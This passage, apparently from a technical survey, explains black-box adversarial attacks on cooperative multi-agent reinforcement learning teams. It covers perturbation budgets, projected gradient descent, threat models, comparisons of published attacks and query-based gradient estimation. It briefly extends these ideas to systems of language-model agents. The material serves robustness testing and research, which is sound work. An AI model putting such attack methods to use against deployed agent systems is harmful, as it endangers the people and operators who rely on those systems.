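# Black-box adversarial attacks on multi-agent AI systems

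## Multi-agent systems and adversarial perturbations

In a multi-agent AI system, two or more agents act in one environment or workflow, and their actions jointly determine the result. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, units in a computer game, or language models that pass work to one another. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system fail. Researchers run these attacks, mostly in simulation, to test how robust the system is. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot read the agents' weights, gradients or, for language models, internal prompts.

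Most published work concerns cooperative reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to raise a reward that the whole team shares. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first study of such teams under attack, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Work on groups of language models is newer and scarcer.

### Agents, observations and a shared reward

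Suppose two robots must lift a heavy crate together, one at each end. Each robot is an agent. At every time step, it receives an observation, which might include the distance from its gripper to the crate and a reading of how firmly its partner grips the other end. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action, either lift or wait. The two actions together form the joint action, which determines the team reward, a single number that both robots receive.

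| | Partner lifts | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lifts | 10 | −5 |
| Robot waits | −5 | 0 |

If two robots lift a crate together, it goes up, but if only one lifts, the crate tips over and the team does worse than if neither had moved. One robot's mistake therefore turns the best outcome into the worst, even though the other robot acted correctly. Test problems in the field often have this structure. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compares training methods on tasks that include the "climbing game", in which the best joint action earns a reward of 11 and a change of action by one of the two agents can reduce it to −30.

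The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the actions and observations open to each agent, and rules for how states, observations and rewards arise. At each step, the world is in a state s, and every agent i picks an action aᵢ based on what it has observed so far. The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) yields the team reward R(s, a) and moves the world to a new state, with some element of chance. Each agent then receives a new observation oᵢ. Training looks for the joint policy (one policy per agent) with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. An attacker tries to reduce this expected return.

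In a partially observable system, no agent receives the state s itself. In the combat tasks of *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a unit observes only what lies within a radius of nine and cannot distinguish a distant teammate from a dead one. Memory helps. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history. But a policy with memory also carries a false reading into later steps.

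Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems. With two actions, two possible observations and five time steps, each of two robots has 2³¹ deterministic policies, and the pair has 2⁶² joint ones. Learning algorithms therefore work from samples, and most of the situations a team could meet never occur in training.

### Training together, acting apart

During training, which usually takes place in a simulator, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution, and Amato describes it as the most common one in the field. A team deployed this way has no central component that compares the agents' observations. If an attacker falsifies one robot's reading of the crate, the other robot's accurate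 reading will not correct the error unless the designers have added a channel for that purpose.

Two training algorithms recur in the attack experiments. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm of the same name, which gives each agent a network that estimates the value of its own actions. QMIX combines these estimates into a team value that never falls when an agent's own value rises, so the team reaches the joint action with the highest estimate when each agent picks its own best action. TheMAPPO algorithm trains each policy by proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy moves at each update. It adds a second network that estimates the team's future reward from global information and is used only during training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested MAPPO on four benchmarks.

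To alter a QMIX agent's choice, an attacker has to change which action has the highest value, whereas a MAPPO agent produces a probability for each action, so the attacker has to shift those probabilities. Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX cannot perfectly represent tasks in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time, as with the crate, where lifting is right only if the partner lifts too. With either algorithm, designers often let interchangeable agents share one set of weights, as Yu and colleagues did on nearly all their tasks. A team of ten may then be ten copies of a single network, so a weakness in one is likely to be present in the others.

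### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an agent's observation o without changing the state of the environment. The policy receives o + δ and, if the attack works, picks a worse action.

A large enough change would fool any policy, so the attacker works under a budget. This is usually a maximum change ε to each feature (each number in the observation). The limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any feature. For example, a perturbation of (0.10, −0.04) has an L∞ norm of 0.10. The norm does not depend on how many features change, so an attacker with a budget of 0.10 may change all of them by that amount at once.

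The meaning of a given ε depends on the scale of the features. Samvelyan and colleagues divide every feature by its maximum, so ε = 0.1 lets an attacker misreport a unit's health by a tenth of full health. Budgets from different environments are therefore not directly comparable. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) reports some results at budgets between 0.05 and 0.15 for warehouse and StarCraft tasks and up to 0.75 for a foraging game. Readers cannot tell which of these attacks was milder without knowing the range of each feature.

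The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed observations. Lin and colleagues report an average L1 norm of 8.3 on an observation with 96 features, each between −1 and 1. That is less than 0.09 per feature if the change is spread evenly, but it is also enough to swing four features from one end of their range to the other, and a reader can't tell from the L1 norm alone how the change was distributed.

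In a team, the budget also includes how many agents the attacker perturbs and how often. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the perturbation rate as the share of time steps under attack, and they set it at 100 per cent in their main comparison. They perturb one agent at a time, while one of the methods they compare against perturbs the whole team. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore differ tenfold or more in how much of the team's input they alter.

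### Projected gradient descent

Within a budget, the attacker still has to find a δ that does harm. The most common tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss J, a number that grows as the policy becomes less likely to take its original action, and it needs the gradient of J, which gives for each feature the direction and rate at which J changes when that feature increases. In the form that Andam and colleagues use, each round computes

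x(k+1) = clip[ x(k) + α · sign(∇J(x(k))) ]

1. Start from the true observation, x(0) = o.
2. Compute the gradient of J at the current point and keep only its signs, +1 or −1 for each feature.
3. Move every feature by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip the result: pull any feature that has moved more than ε from its true value back to that limit, and any feature outside its legal range back inside. This is the "projection".
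5. Repeat for K rounds.

Suppose the first robot observes two features, each between 0 and 1: its distance to the crate, truly 0.20, and the firmness of its partner's grip, truly 0.60. Suppose also that its policy lifts whenever the margin m = 3 × grip − 2 × distance − 0.95 is above zero, and otherwise waits. On the true observation m = 0.45, so the robot lifts. The attacker takes J = −m. The gradient is (+2, −3), so distance should go up and grip should go down. With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, three rounds give:

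| Round | Distance | Grip | Margin m | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | lift |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.25 | lift |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.05 | lift |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.05 | wait |

In the third round, the step alone would have moved the features to 0.32 and 0.48, but clipping brought both back to the limit. The robot now waits while its partner, whose observation is unaltered, lifts, and the team reward drops from 10 to −5. With a budget of 0.08, the margin would have stopped at 0.05 and the attack would have failed.

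This policy is linear, so its gradient is constant and one large step would have worked as well. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the observation, so PGD recomputes it each round. Andam and colleagues run ten rounds with steps of ε/10. The one-step version, with α = ε, is called the fast gradient sign method.

A perturbation's success depends mostly on the sign of the change to each feature. In the example, only one of the four possible sign combinations makes the robot wait, so full-size noise with random signs succeeds one time in four. The odds worsen with more features. If 96 features all carry equal weight, a perturbation with every sign right shifts the margin by 96 units. Random signs mostly cancel, typically shifting it by about ten units, the square root of 96, and half the time in the wrong direction. An attacker who cannot read the network cannot compute the right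 signs directly, and must either obtain them another way or attack without them.

### Any wrong action, or a chosen one

The attack on the lifting robot was untargeted because the attacker wanted the robot to take any action other than its original one. A targeted attack aims at one chosen action. If the robot could also let go of the crate, a targeted attacker might prefer that to waiting, and would run PGD to raise the score of "let go" instead of lowering the score of "lift".

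The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters more for teams than for image classifiers, because many wrong actions do a team little harm. With a classifier, any wrong label often serves the attacker's purpose. Lin and colleagues found that under an untargeted fast gradient sign attack on one StarCraft agent, the team scored 28.7 per cent on their performance measure, compared with 3.4 per cent when that agent acted at random. An iterative, targeted version, aimed at the action that the victim's own network rated lowest, reduced the win rate to 7.33 per cent. Even that did less damage than random actions, because a perturbation within budget does not always produce the action the attacker wants.

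Chen and colleagues also try to induce a chosen action, but they use the Carlini–Wagner method. It searches for the smallest perturbation that produces that action, whereas PGD searches for the most harmful perturbation within a fixed budget. The term "targeted" is not used uniformly, and Andam and colleagues apply it to attacks on a selected subset of agents, which can use either kind of perturbation.

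All of these attacks happen at test time, after training has ended and the victims' weights are fixed. In training-time poisoning, the attacker tampers with rewards, observations or the environment while the agents are learning, so that they learn the wrong policy. Poisoning requires access to the training process and is a separate line of research with its own methods and defences.

### The benchmarks

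Six simulated environments supply most of the test cases.

- In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each learned agent controls one unit in a battle against an army that the game's scripted AI commands.
- Google Research Football, the work of Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, is a physics-based 3D simulator in which agents play football against a rule-based team.
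- The multi-agent particle environments are small two-dimensional navigation tasks, some of which require the agents to communicate.
- In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents on a grid collect food, and they can pick up an item only if the levels of the agents loading it add up to at least the item's own level.
- In the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots with a narrow view of their surroundings bring requested shelves to workstations, and only a completed delivery earns a reward.
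- Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, introduced, divides the control of a single simulated robot among several agents.

LBF is closest to the crate example, especially in its strictest setting, where every agent must load the item at the same moment. Football is less similar than it looks. Yu and colleagues note that each agent's observation in their short practice scenarios already contains the full state, so those scenarios test coordination without partial observability.

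The scores also need careful interpretation. SMAC's default reward gives points for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning, so a team can lose every battle and still earn much of the reward. On one map, an attack by Chen and colleagues cut the win rate from 100 per cent to zero, while the reward fell from 20 to 9.02. Their two particle tasks have no wins or losses, only a return that is negative even without an attack. Return alone can also hide how a team fails, so *Coordination Matters* (2026) supplements it with counts of failed loading attempts in LBF and cancelled movements in RWARE.

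One version of MAPPO reached a median win rate of at least 84 per cent on all 23 SMAC maps that Yu and colleagues tested, so poor training is not the obvious explanation when such a team collapses under a perturbation.

### Systems of language-model agents

The newer kind of multi-agent system consists of language models. In a common design, a coordinator splits the user's request into parts and sends them to sub-agents that specialise in tasks such as searching documents, writing code or sending messages. The sub-agents return their results, and the coordinator combines them into an answer. Some of the terms used for robots also apply here. An agent's observation is the text in front of it, its action is the text or tool call it produces, and the joint action determines whether the user gets what they asked for. These systems usually have no numerical team reward, so researchers judge success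 by whether the system completed the task or did something it should not have done.

The budget ε does not carry over to text. A grip reading can change from 0.60 to 0.59, and a slightly different reading usually means a slightly different situation. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so "lift" cannot be changed to a token that is only slightly closer to "wait". Models convert tokens into lists of numbers internally, and one can perturb those numbers slightly, but the result generally does not correspond to any text, and an outside attacker can only supply text.

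A small edit to a message can greatly change its meaning. "Lift at 10:00" and "Lift at 19:00" differ by one character, but two robots lifting a crate together will drop it if each receives a different version. A paraphrase may change nearly every word without changing the instruction. Researchers who attack language-model systems therefore have to limit the attacker in other ways, such as by the number of edits, the length of the inserted text, or which messages and documents the attacker may modify. These limits lack the simple geometric meaning of ε, so robustness figures for language-model systems can't be compared directly with those for systems where ε bounds the perturbation.

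## What the attacker knows, and what white-box attacks assume

In their 2020 experiments, Lin and colleagues had full access to the agent they attacked, and they used gradients computed from its weights to falsify its observations. Their attack first finds an action that would harm the team, then finds a change to the agent's observations that makes it take that action. Later attackers who cannot read the weights often follow the same plan.

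### The two-step attack

The target was a team of five StarCraft units, two Stalkers and three Zealots, trained with QMIX, that won almost every battle. The researchers chose one Stalker in advance as the victim, reasoning that an intruder in a distributed system may get into one machine but not all of them.

The Q-values from the victim's own network are an imperfect guide to which action would do the most harm. Each one estimates the return if the agent takes a given action now and its best actions afterwards. The lowest Q-value therefore marks the worst action for an agent that is free to recover at the next step, but the attacker means to prevent that recovery. QMIX's estimate of the team's value has the same weakness, because it is trained as if every agent chooses its best action.

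Lin and colleagues therefore trained a replacement policy for the victim to minimize the team's return. The other four units kept their fixed policies. Fixed teammates are part of the victim's environment, so the search becomes ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. To measure how much harm each choice of action could do, the researchers controlled the Stalker directly, without any perturbation, and played 500 games per method.

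| How the Stalker's actions were chosen | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest team value according to QMIX | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest Q-value in its own network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy with a penalty on hard-to-induce actions | 9.35 | 0% |

The ranking supports their argument that causing wrong actions is not the same as lowering the team's reward. Under the two lowest-value rules, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight, stayed hidden, and was still alive when its team had lost. Under the learned policies, it hid until the team was almost beaten, then approached the enemy and got itself killed. It sometimes also lured teammates away.

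The same figures show how much this team depended on each member. When one of the five units acted randomly, the team lost about five-sixths as much reward as in the worst case in the table, so the learned policy could reduce the reward only a little further. The choice of action would presumably matter more on a map that four units could win without the fifth.

### Inducing the chosen action

In the second step, the attacker no longer controls the victim directly and must alter its observation to make it take the chosen action. The iterative gradient method needed an average L1 change of 20.4. Lin and colleagues did better by adapting JSMA, an existing method that alters only the most influential features. It looks for a feature that raises the value of the target action while lowering the values of the others. Such features were hard to find in StarCraft because changing the victim's reported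 health, for example, tends to move all the values in the same direction.

Their solution was to change two features at once. Suppose that raising feature A by one step raises the target action's value by 1.0 and its rival's by 0.4, while raising feature B lowers them by 0.3 and 0.9. Either change alone moves both values in the same direction. Together they raise the target's value by 0.7 and lower the rival's by 0.5. With 96 features, the attacker has 4,560 pairs to score, which requires the gradient of every action's value. If small changes fail to produce the target action, the attacker tries larger ones.

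Some target actions stay out of reach at any permitted size. A perturbation that fails to produce the worst action may do less harm than one that reliably produces a merely bad action. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training of the adversarial policy, which at each step minimises

(y − Q(o, a))² + λd²

Q(o, a) is the adversarial policy's value estimate for action a, and y is the estimate that the observed reward implies, as in standard Q-learning. The new part is d, the gap in Q-value between the target action and the action the victim would have taken. A large gap suggests that it will be hard to make the victim take the target action, and λ sets how much weight the gap gets.

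The penalty helped only slightly. It raised the loss of team reward from 10.54 to 10.62 and lowered the average L1 change from 9.01 to 8.33. In a version of the attack with a small fixed step size, the team still won 81 per cent of its games with the penalty and 83 per cent without it. At that step size, the crude rule of aiming for the victim's lowest Q-value worked far better, reducing the team's win rate to 2 per cent. This counts against the penalty, since the lowest-valued action has the largest gap in any given situation. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two rules lead the Stalker into different situations.

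The best combination reduced the team reward from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate from 98.9 per cent to zero. (The detailed results give the win rate without an attack as 99.80 per cent, but this does not affect the conclusion.) Perturbing a Stalker's observations lowered the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 points lost when its actions were directly controlled.

Researchers still use the two-step pattern. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks teams that must also respect safety constraints. It selects the target actions of all the compromised agents jointly, allowing for how the remaining agents might counteract them, and then searches for bounded perturbations that produce those actions. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again attacks a single Stalker on the same map. It reports a larger loss of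 reward than a baseline called FGSMLW, whose name suggests the gradient method aimed at the lowest Q-value. If so, the baseline is one of the weaker attacks of 2020.

### What the attacker must already have

The two-step attack requires the victim's weights, the ability to see and change its observations, and an environment for training the adversarial policy. How realistic each requirement is depends on where the system runs and who can reach it.

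Critics of white-box assumptions object most often to the requirement that the attacker know the weights. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) argues that an outsider may find it prohibitively hard to obtain the architecture, weights and gradients of an autonomous vehicle. This argument is most convincing when the policy runs on a guarded server. If a robot carries its policy on board, someone who gets hold of the robot may be able to extract the weights. If the team shares one set of weights, extracting them from one robot gives the attacker the weights of every robot on the team.

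Observations are easier to read in some systems than in others. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which chooses the vehicle's actions. Anyone who intercepts that feed can read the policy's input, unless the operator has encrypted it. If the sensor and the policy share a circuit board, there is no network link to intercept. The current observation may not be enough, however. The QMIX agents in the 2020 experiment have recurrent networks, so their choices depend on the whole episode so far. To compute the right gradient, the attacker must have followed the victim from the start of the episode or be able to read its memory.

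Researchers mostly take for granted that the attacker can change observations. Inkawhich and colleagues remark that every threat model at the time, including their own, assumed this. Andam and colleagues write that they study how to generate perturbations, not how the adversary gains the ability to inject them. They compare this access to intercepting messages in transit and to spoofing GPS or LiDAR, but these are analogies, not documented attacks on teams of agents. The analogies are also imperfect, since a false GPS signal changes the features that depend on position, whereas the attack on the Stalker could change any of its 96 features at every time step, including the reported health of other units.

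An intruder who has broken into the victim's computer might not need perturbations, since controlling the Stalker directly did the same damage. Observation attacks matter most when the attacker can reach the sensor or the link from it, but not the machine that chooses the actions. In that situation, limiting the size of the perturbation makes sense if someone is checking the readings.

It is easy to overlook that these attacks assume access to the environment, because every benchmark comes with one. An attacker of a real warehouse would have to build a simulator or obtain the operator's. Inkawhich and colleagues call unlimited access to the target's environment a rather unrealistic assumption. For a team, the simulator must also contain the teammates. The adversarial policy learns what hurts the team from how the other four units respond, so the attacker must be able to run those four policies,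 but doesn't need to read their weights. The simulator does not have to be perfect, though. Li and colleagues trained their attacking agent in simulation, froze it, and used it successfully among ten real robots whose task was to gather in one place.

### Why test with full access anyway

Many papers call white-box attackers unrealistic but still recommend using them in tests. *Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper on defences, calls them the most destructive attackers, says that real adversaries cannot obtain white-box access, and concludes that these attackers are better suited to research and robustness testing. The two positions are consistent because the tester is usually the developer, who already has the weights and can compute gradients directly, which takes less work than estimating them.

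The main argument for white-box testing is that it gives a better estimate of the worst case. If a black-box attack fails, the team may be robust, or the attacker may have lacked the information to find its weakness. Full access mostly rules out the second explanation. An attacker with the weights can also do anything an outsider can, so the strongest possible white-box attack is at least as harmful as the strongest possible black-box attack with the same budget and powers.

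Published attacks are not the strongest possible ones, however. Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM, their black-box method, with the 2020 white-box attack. On one StarCraft map, AdapAM reduced the win rate to zero, while the white-box attack left it at 25 per cent. The white-box attacker had the gradients but could target only one fixed victim, whereas AdapAM could choose a new one at every step. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much access to the weights helps. A better test would give the white-box attacker the same choice of victims.

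A similar reversal occurs with single robots. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that has recordings of safe behaviour but no access to the victim's internals. In seven of 15 combinations of environment and budget, this attack caused more safety violations than every other attack with the same access. In those seven, it also caused more than reference attacks that could read the victim's critics, the networks that estimate its future reward and safety cost. Full access gives an attacker better information, but the attack still needs the right objective, so a developer who sees no damage from one standard white-box attack has not established the worst case.

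The other argument for white-box tests is that weights may not stay secret. An attacker with enough queries can train an approximate copy of a model (model extraction). Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*, expect progress in extraction to make black-box attacks stronger. Developers also publish weights. In the main experiments of Fan and colleagues, four of the five controllers were checkpoints that other researchers had released, so anyone could have attacked them with full access.

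Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A neural policy has no key to replace if its weights leak, so the operator may have to train a new policy. Retraining on the same task may not help much, because perturbations computed on one model often work on another.

White-box tests can reveal weaknesses, but they do not estimate risk. If a team collapses under a perturbation that only its developer could compute, it is still unclear how likely an outsider is to find that weakness. Andam and colleagues describe a trade-off in which assuming a less knowledgeable attacker makes the threat model apply to more real systems, but also makes attacks harder to design and typically less effective.

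### Degrees of access

Several kinds of black-box attacker fall between full access and no access. The table shows what each would learn from the lifting robot. The robot computes a margin from its distance and grip readings, and lifts whenever that margin is above zero.

| Access | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Queries with scores | For any readings it submits, such as (0.20, 0.60), the margin: 0.45 |
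| Queries with actions only | For any readings it submits, the action: "lift" |
| Observation–action pairs | The readings that actually occurred, with the action that followed each |
| Observations only | The readings that occurred, without the actions |
| Write access only | Nothing, though it can still add a perturbation to the readings |

Queries let the attacker test how the robot would act in situations that haven't occurred. An attacker who only watches the robot can't learn how it responds to a grip of 0.10 if the partner never holds on that loosely. If the robot returns scores, each answer also shows how close it was to choosing a different action, which is useful for estimating gradients. Suya and colleagues make the same distinctions for classifiers and add an intermediate case, in which the model returns scores only for its top few labels.

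The number of queries an attacker can make depends on the deployment. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the risk of raising suspicion as constraints. They also describe an attacker whose own hardware runs the model in an encrypted enclave, which allows unlimited queries but keeps the weights hidden. For a robot, a query may mean staging a physical situation or feeding signals into a sensor, so thousands of queries would be slow and conspicuous. In a simulator that includes the robot's policy, that many queries would be routine, so an experiment should state where the queries take place.

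An attacker who can only observe may see some or all of what passes between an agent and its environment. Inkawhich and colleagues define four levels of access for a single agent: the attacker sees only the states, the states and actions, the states and rewards, or all three. An attacker who can't see the rewards does not know what the agent is trying to achieve, and one who can't see the actions does not know what the agent is able to do.

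These levels overlap, because an attacker with "observations only" can sometimes infer actions too. In the video game *Breakout*, successive frames show how the paddle moved, which reveals roughly which action the agent took. Inkawhich and colleagues used this to attack agents whose actions they could not see. In a team, the attacker may also be able to infer some actions from what the agents see of each other, such as when one robot's camera shows what its partner just did.

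A threat model for a team must also specify how many agents' observations the attacker can access. The Misalign attack of Andam and colleagues uses only observations, and as few as 1,000 time steps can be enough. But it learns to predict each agent's observation from those of all the others, so the attacker needs access to the whole team's observations at once. In a team whose agents act separately, no agent has that access.

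Andam and colleagues designed their Hadamard attack for an attacker with only write access. This attacker still knows the number of agents, the number of features in each observation and the legal range of the features' values. Without this information, it could not construct a perturbation of the right length or keep it within bounds.

Less access does not always mean a weaker attack in practice. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker the classifier's top label and its confidence in that label, and adapted a leading search method to this setting. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted method did better than the best earlier attack designed for the same information, but usually did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. The confidence score was not the cause, since an attacker can always ignore it. The label-only attack did better because researchers had worked much longer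 on attacks of that kind.

Recordings and simulators can replace queries. Fan and colleagues sent no queries to the victim while preparing their attack. They used 20 recorded episodes, about 6,000 time steps, which did not have to come from the victim. They also trained their own agent in an environment matched to the victim's task, where they could observe its rewards. For an attacker without a simulator, such an environment is harder to obtain than a few thousand queries, so access to an environment has to be listed separately from access to the victim.

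### Knowledge and power

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from its ability to change it. An attacker that can read every model weight but can't interfere with the system can predict failures but not cause them. Controlling one robot is enough to make it drop a crate at any time, even if the attacker knows nothing about the system.

In research on teams, the attacker usually has one of two powers. In an observation attack, the attacker edits what an agent observes, within a budget, but the agent's own policy still chooses the action. In an adversarial policy attack, the attacker controls one team member and can make it take any action available to it, but cannot edit anyone's observations. In AMI, an adversarial policy attack by Li and colleagues, the victims receive accurate observations of a teammate that is behaving badly.

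Each side considers the other's assumption unrealistic. Li and colleagues object that observation attacks may require arbitrary changes to a camera's pixels at every time step. Chen and colleagues, who edit observations, reply in effect that attackers are rarely allowed to control an agent's actions in practice. Both are right about some systems. A computing cluster that accepts outside workers lets anyone who joins control a team member, and every driver on a public road controls a car that others must react to. A warehouse whose owner operates all the robots gives outsiders no such control, and falsifying a sensor reading may be easier there.

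The two kinds of power also have different limits. An attacker who edits observations must keep each edit within a bound ε, while one who controls an agent can choose its worst action at every step. When a study compares the two by loss of reward, the result partly reflects what each attacker was allowed to do. Chen and colleagues make such a comparison, with AMI as a baseline. AMI controlled a fixed agent completely and still did less damage than AdapAM in all eight environments against teams with ordinary training, but only AdapAM could switch from one agent to another.

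### What counts as black-box

Researchers agree that a black-box attacker cannot read the model's weights, but they agree on little else about the term. For image classifiers, *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) applies it to an attacker that can query the system for labels, and calls an attacker without access "blind". *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), by contrast, classes attacks that use queries as grey-box, because they extract information from the victim, and reserves "black-box" for attacks that rely on other models. It is also unclear whether a black-box attacker knows the model's architecture. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) notes that much of the black-box literature assumes it does.

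The attacker in AdapAM needs more information than the paper's "strict black-box" label suggests. Chen and colleagues say that the attacker can access only the team's observations and actions, and AdapAM does learn a substitute model from these instead of reading the real weights. But the policy that picks the victim and the target action takes the global state as input at every step of the attack, and in a partially observable task even the victims don't receive that state. The policy also learns from the team's reward with the sign reversed, so the attacker must be able to measure how well the team is doing.

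AdapAM's threat model also gives the attacker full control of the victim's actions during training, which the paper compares to a driver taking over from an autonomous car. The published training procedure does not appear to use that control, since it collects data by injecting perturbed observations and letting the victim act on them. AdapAM can fairly be called "black-box" in the ordinary sense because it never reads the weights, but not "strict", because a third party outside the system would rarely have the global state and the reward.

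The term "black-box" will mislead readers of AMI who take it to mean an outsider with little access. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the victims' models, alter their observations or choose which agent to control. During the attack, the controlled agent relies on its own history of observations, as its teammates do, which is less information than AdapAM's attacker has. During training, however, AMI's attacker has the global state and a reward, and it learns to predict the victims' actions from examples. It also controls a team member from the start.

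Andam and colleagues try to settle such questions with a table that lists, for each attack, which of the policy, observations, actions, reward and environment the attacker knows and which it manipulates. In the 2020 attack, the attacker knows all five. AdapAM is marked as black-box, with the attacker knowing everything except the policy. Misalign requires knowledge of the observations, and Hadamard requires none. The AdapAM entry matches the method Chen and colleagues describe but contradicts their claim to use only observations and actions.

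The table is useful, but it comes from a paper that compares its own attacks with rival ones, and the columns cover the respects in which the paper's own attacks require little. It omits AMI and does not record how many agents the attacker has to watch or perturb. AdapAM perturbs one agent at a time, whereas Misalign observes the whole team and, in its basic form, perturbs every agent. The table also does not separate what an attacker needs while preparing an attack, which a simulator may supply, from what the attacker needs while carrying it out, which only the deployed system can supply. The table below lists these separately for the five attacks, according to the papers that introduced them.

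| Attack | While preparing | While attacking | Power during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step attack (Lin and colleagues) | Environment with teammates, reward, control of the victim's actions | Victim's weights and observations | Edits the observations of one fixed agent |
| AdapAM (Chen and colleagues) | Environment, global state, reward, observation–action pairs | Global state, chosen victim's observation | Edits the observations of one agent, chosen at each step |
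| AMI (Li and colleagues) | Simulator with teammates, global state, reward, victims' actions | Controlled agent's own observations | Controls the actions of one fixed agent |
| Misalign (Andam and colleagues) | Observations of all agents | Observations of all agents | Edits the observations of all agents or a chosen subset |
| Hadamard (Andam and colleagues) | Number of agents, size and range of observations | Nothing further | Edits the observations of all agents or a subset |

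These rows have no single order from weak to strong. An intruder who has taken over one robot could run AMI but not Misalign, while someone who has tapped the network that carries every robot's readings could run Misalign but not AMI. In practice, a row matters for a particular system if somebody could really get the access it describes.

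## Obtaining a gradient without the weights

To use projected gradient descent, an attacker must know whether raising or lowering each feature of the victim's observation makes the victim more likely to take the wrong action. An attacker who cannot read the weights has two standard ways to find out. One is to query the victim with slightly altered observations and measure how its output changes. The other is to train a substitute model that imitates the victim, compute the gradient on the substitute, and rely on the resulting perturbation to fool the victim too.

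### Measuring the gradient with queries

In the method of finite differences, the attacker moves one feature up and down by a small step h, holds the others fixed, and compares the two losses:

∂J/∂xⱼ ≈ [J(x + h·eⱼ) − J(x − h·eⱼ)] / 2h

Here eⱼ is a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The lifting robot from the earlier example lifts when its margin m = 3 × grip − 2 × distance − 0.95 is above zero, and its true reading is distance 0.20 and grip 0.60. With h = 0.01, the margin is 0.43 at a distance of 0.21 and 0.47 at 0.19, so the slope for distance is −0.04/0.02 = −2. The margin is 0.48 at a grip of 0.61 and 0.42 at 0.59, so the slope for grip is +3. Since J = −m, the gradient of J is (+2, −3), exactly what an attacker with the weights would have computed.

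That took four queries, two per feature. The Stalker that Lin and colleagues attacked has 96 features, so estimating its gradient once takes 192 queries. The table applies the same calculation to other tasks, using the observation sizes that Andam and colleagues list.

| Task | Features per agent | Agents | Queries for one agent | Queries for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid | 15 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
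| StarCraft, Stalkers and Zealots | 96 | 5 | 192 | 960 |
| Warehouse, 7 × 7 view | 351 | 4 | 702 | 2,808 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 Marines | 285 | 27 | 570 | 15,390 |

These figures are for one gradient at one time step. Ten rounds of projected gradient descent need ten gradients, so attacking the Stalker would take 1,920 queries per time step. Moving each feature in only one direction cuts the number of queries per gradient from 192 to 97 but gives a less accurate slope. The lost accuracy matters less because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each slope, and the sign is most likely to be wrong for features that have little effect.

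The method also needs scores. If the robot reports only its action, all four queries return "lift", and the attacker measures a slope of zero for both features. A continuous action, such as a steering angle, can itself serve as a score because it shifts slightly when the input does. If a policy samples its actions from its probabilities, the attacker can also estimate those probabilities by repeating the same query. But estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 repetitions, and attacking the Stalker would require this for 192 different observations.

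An attacker querying a live team must also get all the answers before the environment moves on, and the robot may carry out each answer as an action. If the victim has recurrent memory, every query changes that memory, so the attacker must restore it before the next query.

### Sampling fewer features

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the number of queries. They attacked single agents and assumed access to either an executable copy shipped to customers or an online service. For agents that choose among discrete actions, they used the victim's Q-values to find its lowest-rated action, then measured how much each change to the input moved the victim towards that action.

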